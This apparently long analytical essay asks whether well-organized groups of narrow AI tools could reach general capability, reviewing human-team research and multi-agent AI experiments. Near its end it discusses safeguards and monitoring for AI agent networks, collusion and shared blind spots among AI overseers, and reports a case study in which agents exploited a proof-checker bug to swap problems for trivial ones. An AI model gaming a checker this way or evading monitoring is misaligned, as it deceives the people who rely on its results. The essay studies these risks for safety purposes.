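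If each astronomer had put her facts on a form, a simple program could have removed the duplicates and counted six advantages against four. No first impression would have biased the count, whereas groups of AI agents that discuss such problems in words, as in recent experiments, might behave more like people. The program example supports the stronger claim for one step, pooling facts in a common format. Somebody would still have had to decide what counts as an advantage and that all advantages count equally. An astronomer who knows that one site floods every spring may not think to write it down if the form covers only the sky.

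### Knowing who knows what

Pooling every fact is impractical in a large group. None of the nearly 3,000 people behind ATLAS could have listened to everything the others knew, so people in such groups need to know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term "transactive memory" for this arrangement in the 1980s, and his first examples were couples. One partner may remember birthdays while the other remembers when the car needs a service, and each can use the other's memory by asking.

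The saving grows with the size of the group. If only one of an engineer's ten colleagues can answer a question, and she asks them one at a time in random order, she will ask 5.5 people on average. If only one of 3,000 colleagues can answer it, she will ask about 1,500. With an accurate idea of who knows what, she asks one person in either case. She doesn't need to understand the field the answer comes from, although she has to understand the answer well enough to use it. Transactive memory therefore helps explain how the weaker claim can be true of very large groups.

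Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators lacked this kind of knowledge. For months they did not know that the spacecraft's own velocity calculations existed, or whom to ask about them.

*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) treats memory as one of three parts of c, along with attention and reasoning. Its model fitted best in established groups, whose members had time to learn about one another. That is consistent with the study of inventors, whose partnerships became more valuable with experience. But the analysis uses the same numbers of studies, people and groups as Riedl's pooled analysis, so it appears to reinterpret existing data rather than provide a new replication.

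A directory, such as Drexler's proposed system for sending each task to a nearby service, can do part of this work without any general intelligence. It works when somebody can state the question and the system can recognize which specialty it belongs to. Colleagues who know one another well can do more. An engineer who mentions an odd vibration over lunch may hear that someone in another group saw the same thing last year, even though she did not ask a question and would not have known where to look in a directory.

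### The range of abilities in these experiments

Groups might still need intelligent members even if members' intelligence explained none of the differences between these groups. Height may barely predict which professional basketball players score the most, because nearly all of them are tall, but a team of people of ordinary height would still lose to them.

The same thing happens to correlations in general. Suppose ability has a correlation of 0.6 with performance across a wide population. In a sample whose members vary only a quarter as much in ability, with everything else unchanged, the correlation falls to about 0.18. Ability matters just as much in this sample, but it varies too little to produce a strong correlation. All the experiments on c and on hidden profiles used people, so they compared different levels of human ability but never compared human ability with something much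 narrower.

The effects of organization are well supported within that range. A rule about what to report, a devil's advocate or a sense of who knows what can improve a group's decisions without making any member more intelligent. The experiments do not test the stronger claim, because each of these aids relies on people with many abilities that no test measured. Even the lowest-scoring students in Blanchard's study could presumably follow instructions for several unfamiliar tests and discuss their answers, in most cases with someone they had just met.

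## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can vary the members of an AI group far more than psychologists can vary the members of a human one. They can keep the group's rules fixed and swap its members for weaker or stronger models, or keep the members and change the rules. In most of these experiments, an agent is a large language model that a program calls repeatedly, giving it a role, some tools and messages from other agents.

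### Sixteen clue cards

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) varied both the members of the groups and the rules. The preprint defines an "institution" as a set of rules for who sees what, which reports count as evidence, how the group updates its shared record, and in what form the final decision-maker receives that record.

One experiment uses a puzzle with 12 possible answers, A to L, and 16 clue cards. Each card gives one restriction, for example that the answer is neither K nor E, and no single card is enough. The group works in four steps:

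1. Each worker receives some of the cards.
2. The worker copies each card into a record with a fixed format.
3. A check compares the record with the card the worker saw and rejects errors.
4. The accepted records go into a shared table, and a final model reads the table and chooses an answer.

Han dealt the cards in three ways. In the first two, the same card could go to more than one worker.

| Deal | Decisive clues that reached the table | Puzzles with only one answer left | Accuracy |
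|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 workers, 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With three workers and two cards each, at most six of the 16 cards reached the group, so the group could not have identified the answer for certain, however intelligent it was. An accuracy of 26% is about what a model would get by guessing among four remaining candidates.

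Han then compared an organized model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to an unorganized one with 70 billion. Both made five calls per puzzle. Over 50 puzzles, the smaller model was more accurate by 58 percentage points, with a 95% range of 44 to 72. Han attributes this to the larger model's partial views of the cards, which kept it from inferring restrictions it never saw together. The result therefore doesn't show how the larger model would have done if it had seen all 16 cards at once.

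In this puzzle, organization made up for a large difference in ability because the work left to the members was easy. The workers copied cards, and the final model crossed off answers. An ordinary program could do both once the cards were in a fixed format. This result supports the stronger claim for pooling facts, as the astronomers' form did in the hidden-profile example. But Han had already divided the problem into cards and designed the table.

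Rules for checking evidence also helped. In one task, several reports repeated the same wrong clue, so voting and debate reinforced the mistake. With a rule for checking each report against the original record, the small model beat the unorganized larger model by 68 points. In a separate test, Han inserted one false report in the correct format. Checking reports against the record gave accuracy 50 points higher than checking only their format.

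### When a stronger model needs no rules

The advantage of added rules disappeared for one of the stronger models. Han tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on three other tasks. In the first, later observations replaced earlier ones. In the second, public credentials showed each agent's expertise. In the third, some agents had a reason to report falsely.

For each task, Han measured how much a working rule improved accuracy, then subtracted the improvement produced by a deliberately broken version of the same rule. A difference of zero means the model gained nothing from what the rule was supposed to contribute. DeepSeek gained a lot and Gemini gained less. Claude gained nothing in any of the three tasks, apparently because it could work out the information in the rules from the raw records.

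This is consistent with the clue-card result, because Claude had the raw records for these tasks, whereas the unorganized model in the card puzzle lacked a complete view. A capable member can take over interpreting the evidence, but only if it receives that evidence. Somebody would therefore have to write more explicit rules for a group of bounded tools than for a group of capable general models.

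The study has a single author, and most of its tasks are synthetic. Claude's result is based on ten matched trials per task, so it could have missed a small benefit. Han also simulated reporters who would lie when they gained from it, and found that punishing them did not help unless audits could detect false reports. But when language models played the reporters, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment could not test whether audits would deter lying.

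### Simple agents that can or cannot read one another

Han's smallest models still have some ability in many subjects. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) used much simpler agents. Each agent was a standard optimization algorithm that adjusts a few numbers to raise a score. A group controlled 32 numbers in total, so each agent in a group of eight controlled four.

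Agents differed in whose numbers they could take into account. If the group's score was the average of all 32 numbers, for example, an agent linked to two others would try to raise the average of its own numbers and theirs, because it could not interpret the rest. Meluso and colleagues call an agent with few links a specialist and one with many a generalist. The generalists could interpret more of the other agents' numbers, but they were not more generally intelligent, because every agent in a group used the same algorithm.

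Which kind of group did better depended on how far an agent could move each number in one step. The table gives average scores (from 0 to 1) for groups of eight, with the number of steps they took in brackets.

| Largest move, as a share of the number's range | No links (all specialists) | Every possible link (all generalists) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.956 (11) | 0.896 (14) |
| 1% | 0.937 (76) | 0.873 (59) |
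| 0.1% | 0.628 (97) | 0.674 (91) |

Agents that can make only tiny moves need to know which direction helps the group, and more links give them a better estimate of that direction. Agents that can make large moves have many possible positions to explore. Each extra link gives them more numbers to consider with the same amount of computation, so specialists, which have fewer links, search more thoroughly.

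The type of task mattered too. Groups with many links generally did better at finding new solutions, choosing between options and coordinating decisions. In negotiation tasks, where the agents' goals conflicted, groups did better with mostly specialists and a few generalists connecting them. Meluso and colleagues suggest that agents who can all interpret one another settle too early on a poor compromise, while a few mediators can connect what the others find and still leave them free to explore. However, groups with every possible link did better at negotiation than this pattern predicts. The published effect sizes also include the effect of the task itself, so they don't show how much the links alone contributed.

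These agents are truly narrow, and linking them in the right pattern improved their joint results. But the researchers gave every agent a score that matched the group's goal, and they decided which agents could understand each other. In a real collaboration, learning to understand another specialty may take years, as it did for Harry Collins among the gravitational-wave physicists.

### Two million agents and few replies

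MoltBook is a social network where more than two million AI agents post and reply to one another. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to find out whether collective intelligence appears without anyone organizing it. They added agents that looked like ordinary members but posted problems with known answers.

The hardest problems were 2,158 academic questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Agents left 98.4% of them without a comment. Of all 2,158, discussion threads answered 0.14% correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 15.7% correctly. Even on the 35 questions that received comments, the threads answered 8.6% correctly, compared with 20.0% for Claude.

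An easier test scattered the facts for a school arithmetic problem across several comments. The question might be how many points a basketball player scored in four years, while separate comments gave the 40 games she played each year and the 21 points she scored per game. The answer is 4 × 40 × 21 = 3,360. Ordinary members ignored 93 of the 103 problems, but 11 of their 12 attempts at the others were correct. In the simplest test, agents only had to continue a counting sequence, but 35 of 50 posts got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the other 15 gave the right next number.

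The agents ran on capable general models, so general ability in the members was not enough to produce integration. But nobody had given them a shared goal or a reason to answer, so the study shows what happens in an unorganized crowd and provides little evidence about a designed team. It also did not test the stronger claim, because it had no comparison group of narrow agents.

### When a team beats a single agent

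Designed teams need a fair comparison as well. A team of five agents may do better than one simply because it uses five times as much computation. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, therefore propose measuring "collaboration gain" as a ratio:

Γ = team's performance / best performance of one agent with the same budget

A ratio above 1 means that the agents did better together than one agent would have done with the same resources.

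Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made comparisons of this kind with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and similar computing budgets, and tested four types of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program simply joined together;
- a centralized team, where an orchestrator assigned and checked the work;
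- a decentralized team, whose members debated with one another;
- a hybrid team, which had an orchestrator and some direct discussion.

The results below are averages across models, and the changes are relative to a single agent.

| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Change with best type | Change with worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
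| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

For financial analysis, Γ was about 63.1 / 34.9 = 1.8. One agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the company's operations, much as in Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork example. The orchestrator then combined the findings. In Minecraft, a building game, a single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the materials and craft the wall. A team assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to separate agents, although every agent could see the materials and looking up the recipe took one step. The extra messages used computation that the team needed for planning.

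Simon's idea of near-decomposability explains most of this difference. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended not to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the best teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. Averaged over all tasks and types of team, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by −0.3%.

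The study reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures are estimates of extra computational work, taken from transcripts, and not failure rates. A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, while independent agents failed 63.0%, a rate only about 1.2 times as high.

Kim and colleagues also tested how capable an orchestrator has to be. In web searches, centralized teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than those with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, whichever of the three companies' models they used. This suggests that agent A in the patchwork example might not have to be the most capable member. But even the weak orchestrators were general-purpose language models. In further trials, centralized teams of mixed models also scored an average of 12.6 points below teams of only strong models.

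### How agent teams fail

Teams can fail in ways that a success rate doesn't reveal. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and their colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 transcripts from seven popular systems. They read 150 closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. They also noted that using a team often improved results on standard tests very little.

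*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes mistakes by two groups of AI agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one group, the agents criticized one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared, much as people in hidden-profile experiments neglect facts that only one member knows. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking the quality of the evidence they had received. A required check might have prevented the second mistake, but probably not the first, because the agents in that group were already checking one another.

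The systems that Cemri and Pan studied had a shared workspace and an orchestrator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that work for different people or organizations and keep some information private. Such an agent may serve its own side faithfully and still harm the joint task. These agents are closer to the member states that withheld data from the integrators of the Europa I rocket. Good results from agents with a single owner may therefore not carry over to a network of services owned by competing companies.

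### Specialists made by prompts

Most "specialists" in these teams are copies of one general model with different instructions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their agents differed only in scale and role prompts, apart from a small trial that combined models from different companies. A model prompted to act as an expert on company filings still has its knowledge of news, programming and how to explain a result to a colleague, and it can use all of that knowledge to interpret an unclear message from another agent.

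Human specialists also have general intelligence, which makes it hard to tell from studies of science whether specialists could be integrated without it. Experiments with language models have a similar problem because the models are also generalists. An 8-billion-parameter model is less capable than a 70-billion-parameter one, but both can follow instructions on many subjects. Comparing them shows what happens when a group's members are weaker, but not what would happen if each member could do only one kind of work.

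Copies of one model are also a poor substitute for a varied group of experts because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who learned from different sources. Even if the copies have different job titles, the team may be less diverse, in Hong and Page's sense, than it appears.

### Systems with narrow parts

The Virtual Lab, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, combined role-playing language models with truly narrow tools. Its task was to design nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) to bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. According to the commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, one agent acted as the principal investigator, others as immunologists, biologists and machine-learning experts, and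 another as a critic who looked for errors.

The agents started with four known nanobodies and built a sequence of programs to improve them. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, evaluated possible mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each altered nanobody would fit against its target, and Rosetta refined the predicted structure. A weighted score combined the results to rank the candidates. The process produced 92 designs, a few of which showed new binding to recent variants in laboratory tests.

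None of the three programs is generally intelligent, and once somebody has written the sequence, an ordinary script can pass results from one to the next. The arrangement is a good example of integration among narrow parts. But language models with broad knowledge chose the programs, ordered them and decided how to weigh their results. People presumably chose the medical problem and did the laboratory work.

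AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, used narrow agents to train broader ones. Meluso and colleagues describe how its developers trained about 900 agents together. Some were "exploiters", which learned to beat a limited range of strategies. The main agents trained against many kinds of opponent, including the exploiters, and reached grandmaster level. The exploiters' narrow skills improved the main agents, but the developers designed the training system that brought them together. The main agents were also broader than the exploiters, at least within the game, so the result was not a team of narrow players that matched a broad one.

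Both systems depended on something broader to arrange their narrow parts. Language models did this in the Virtual Lab, and human engineers did it at DeepMind. Meluso and colleagues likewise arranged their optimizers by writing the scores and choosing the links. These cases include no example of narrow components organizing themselves, but they don't show that it is impossible.

A more direct test of the stronger claim would keep a team's rules fixed and change how broad its members are. Kim and colleagues suggest studying teams of models with extra training in one field, but such models would probably keep much of their earlier breadth. A better comparison would use members trained from the start on one kind of data, as ESM was, and a coordinator trained only to assign work and combine results. Researchers could then give this team and a team of general models the same unfamiliar problem,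 without dividing it up in advance. If the narrow team succeeded, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If it failed, its rules could still be at fault, so the researchers would need to try several forms of organization.

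## What the analogy supports for bounded AI tools

Without a direct test of narrow teams against general ones, the case for bounded AI tools rests largely on the analogy with human science. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Scientific communities produce results that no member fully understands.
2. They can do so mainly because of how they are organized, and not because their members are generally intelligent.
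3. Bounded AI tools could take the specialists' places in a similar organization.
4. The system could also reorganize itself for tasks that nobody had prepared it for.
5. So a well-organized set of bounded tools could have general capability, although none of them has a general mind.

The first step, which is the weaker claim, holds for the design of ATLAS and the classification of finite simple groups, but it implies nothing about how able the members have to be.

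The claim about organization is only partly right. Organization did much to combine specialists' work when the genome project scored every base on a common scale and when Lean checked proofs from people who had never met. But ATLAS's muon panel was organized too, and it still needed critics who understood other groups' designs.

### Two meanings of "bounded"

Whether AI tools could replace the specialists depends on what "bounded" means. It may mean that a tool has narrow abilities, like AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts protein structures and does little else, or only that it has a narrow task, like a general language model assigned to read company filings.

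| | Bounded in competence | Bounded in assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Can it handle a case outside its job description? | Rarely | Often, if it has the relevant information |
| Are human specialists like this? | No | Yes |
| What would success show? | That a group can be general without general members | That general members can work well in limited roles |

Human science is evidence about the right-hand column, because a physicist's job is much narrower than her abilities. Using human science to support the left-hand column changes the meaning of "bounded" partway through the argument.

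Most AI teams also belong on the right, since their specialists are usually one general model with different prompts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, notes that such teams often gain from working in parallel rather than from specializing.

That could change for economic reasons. Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to choose cheaper specialized agents when a leading general model would cost more than the job is worth. They add that the software around a model, which gives it tools and a fixed sequence of steps, can make it better in one field but worse in others.

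### What the proponents now claim

Drexler moved towards the view in the right-hand column after large language models appeared. He had imagined a specialized system for each service, but found a single general technology translating, writing code and answering medical questions. Developers could easily adapt it to each job, so he concluded that generality makes specialization easier.

He also accepted that language models had significantly but not decisively weakened his 2019 report's argument that a single general agent would be more complex than a set of services. He thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected, and that somebody would probably build them.

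But he still holds that a single powerful agent is riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused agents, and he knows of no persuasive argument that the single agent would be more valuable. This claim compares two ways of organizing the same capability, so it could be true even if every component were a general model.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) expect AI's deepest discoveries to come from diverse teams, because such teams search more widely, keep unpopular ideas alive for longer, and let some members take risks while others concentrate on accuracy. One of their examples is research on peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on that idea nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and decisive evidence for bacteria appeared in the 1980s.

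Singer and Garzino Demo argue that nothing in these mechanisms depends on "specifically human features". The simulations by Zollman and by Hong and Page partly support this, but the modellers had supplied the options. In the ulcer case, somebody had to propose the bacterial theory and work out how to test it.

Singer and Garzino Demo do not suggest doing without general members. In the hierarchies they describe, a "principal investigator" agent divides up the goal, assigns the parts and resolves conflicts between the results. They suggest that this agent might be a large general-purpose model. They therefore argue for varied teams over single models, without addressing whether narrow tools would be enough.

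They also set a demanding standard for variety. When a model criticizes its own work, it relies on the same training that produced any mistakes in it. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws. If three reviewers make independent mistakes, all three will miss only 0.8% of the flaws. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a gap in training that all three share, together they will miss 10.1%, and adding more reviewers with the same gap could not bring this below 10%.

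Singer and Garzino Demo count copies of one model given different prompts as a source of diversity, but they expect models with different training data or designs to share fewer mistakes.

### Gaps, designers and integrators

One objection to the analogy is that people use their general intelligence to handle cases the rules don't cover. A defender can reply that most roles use little of it, as when Smith watched the depth gauge on the *Palau*. That may be true of most roles most of the time, but a large project has many chances to need more. Suppose it has 1,000 handovers between groups, each with an independent 0.5% chance of raising a case that no rule covers. Most people will never encounter such a case, but the chance of at least one across the project is 99.3%, and the expected number is five.

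The project could have its tools pass difficult cases to one general problem-solver. This works if the tools can detect which cases are difficult. Once Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster files had the right format, their numbers looked ordinary, so a tool that checked only the format would not have passed them on.

Law suggests a way to reduce the number of such cases. The lawyer Bakshi (2026) argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that much of human problem-solving capacity lies in institutions, and cites Hutchins's study of navigation in support. In the common law, a judge's decision in a new kind of case becomes a precedent, which later judges can follow or distinguish from the case before them. A group of AI tools could similarly record its repairs so it would not have to solve each problem again. But something would have to decide the first case, and judging whether an old decision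 fits new facts can take a good deal of understanding.

Bakshi does not conclude that institutions make general members unnecessary. In Bakshi's account, a general intelligence must be able to take part in a rule-governed institution, which means reasoning about whether its rules are clear, consistent and possible to obey. A tool that only operates under the rules does not meet this standard. Bakshi leaves open whether groups of AI agents can reproduce what institutions do or only add together their members' abilities. The framework is also based on humans, the only known example of general intelligence, and Bakshi acknowledges that some of its requirements may be peculiar to people.

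Another objection is that somebody with general intelligence designed the organization. Drexler replies that design can be a service too, and AI systems already do some of this work. For example, they generate training data for other models and provide feedback on those models' answers.

How far this reply succeeds depends on what the system is for. A system with a fixed set of jobs could run for years on a design that people made, just as a factory needs its designers mainly at the beginning. A system with general capability has to accept jobs that nobody anticipated, so it needs design work for as long as it operates.

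That service might work only for familiar kinds of problem. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that models trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot form new ones. They think it very unlikely that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If the barrier also applies to dividing problems, a design service could reuse divisions people had already found, but might do no better than Ford at discovering unknown dependencies. The hypothesis is unproven, and such a barrier would limit a single general model as well as a set of narrow ones.

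The hardest objection to answer concerns the integrator. If one service can interpret any request, divide it up, choose the tools and combine the results, it may be the general mind that the system was supposed to do without. Drexler comes close to agreeing. He writes that the ability to develop and coordinate general services amounts to general intelligence by any behavioural definition. He also expects the most versatile services to become functional equivalents of general agents that do what people intend. The reply is that even a very capable integrator can have limits:

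- **Task.** It plans the job that a client has given it and nothing else.
- **Time.** It stops when the job is finished and keeps no memory of it.
- **Authority.** It proposes a plan, and people or other services decide whether to carry it out.

Drexler expects systems with bounded goals to fail less severely. But these limits restrict only the integrator's actions. An integrator that must ask permission at every step may be as intelligent as one that can act freely, so his reply addresses safety but doesn't show that the system can work without a general mind.

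The limits also make integration harder. The inventors in Jaravel's study became more productive as they gained experience working together, and a service with no memory would lose that benefit after every job. The integrators of the Europa I rocket lacked the authority to obtain the data they needed. Genewein and colleagues note that human feedback is slow and expensive, which creates pressure to give AI systems more autonomy. The owners of an integrator would therefore often have a reason to relax its limits.

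### When the collection becomes an agent

Even if every component stays within its limits, the collection may have abilities or goals that no component has. General capability and agency can each exist without the other. A market can match buyers and sellers across an economy without pursuing a goal of its own, while a company can pursue the same policy for decades as its staff change. Tomašev and colleagues think AI agents could form both kinds of collective.

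They and Genewein's team both draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit for the idea that a group can have beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. A vote shows how a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments. Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to release a batch of medicine, and the rule is to release it if the test was valid and the result was within the limits.

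| | Was the test valid? | Was the result within the limits? | Release the batch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on the final question, they hold the batch back. If they vote on the first two questions and a program applies the rule to the results, the batch goes out, although two of the three agents think it should not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Someone who asked each agent for its own verdict could therefore predict the wrong decision. One such vote does not make the group an agent, because an agent also needs goals that it keeps and acts on.

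*From AGI to ASI* considers a more ambitious possibility, that groups of AI agents could become superintelligent. By this, Genewein and colleagues mean something like reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. They imagine fully automated corporations in which an AI chief executive could communicate directly with every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. The agents in this scenario already match people on most cognitive tasks, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that specialists can be integrated without a general mind.

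Limiting AI agents to narrow specialties as a safety measure could make it more likely that the system they form becomes an agent itself. If specialization makes AI more efficient, specialized agents will need to coordinate, and Genewein and colleagues think that group agency could easily emerge from that coordination.

Drexler argues that a set of competing services is not equivalent to a single agent with one goal. However, he accepts that tendencies useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring resources, could develop across the system through something like evolution.

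### Safeguards for a patchwork

Most methods for making AI safe assume a single powerful system. Tests designed for such a system could fail to detect a patchwork AGI, because each agent would be less than general when tested alone. A better orchestrator might suddenly make the network far more capable by sending tasks to more suitable agents, even if no other component improved. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

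When many agents each contribute a little to a failure, it may be hard to say who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". They propose four layers of protection: rules for the market where agents trade services, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Under the market rules, for instance, an agent that runs code might reach stored data only through a monitored gateway. Agents would have to prove who owns them, and those taking on high-risk work would pay a deposit and lose it if they acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic controls could slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast.

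If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten, and the failures were independent, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But some of the overseers would be AI systems, and if they ran on the same model as the agents, they could share a blind spot, like the three reviewers.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that many agents may be easier to regulate than a single AI system, because their transactions are visible while a single system's reasoning is hidden. This is a good reason to build systems from separate parts, but only if harmful coordination leaves visible traces, which it may not. Pricing programs, for example, can learn to keep prices high by responding to market signals, without messaging one another. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that a very capable system might generate more requests than people could check.

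A developer may also have to choose between smooth coordination and independent checks. Tomašev and colleagues think it helps that agents can be copies of one model, because this reduces conflict among them. Drexler, by contrast, proposes preventing collusion by using agents with different knowledge, abilities and roles. They would compete to find flaws in one another's proposals and have no memory of earlier encounters.

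Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a check failed. Agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents then told the others that this was cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott.

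All the agents had the same limited assignment, but the group still defeated the check. Narrower programs might not have been able to learn the trick from one another, but they probably could not have recognized it as cheating either. The researchers who ran the study thought the whistleblowers could have contained the problem if given a way to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters.
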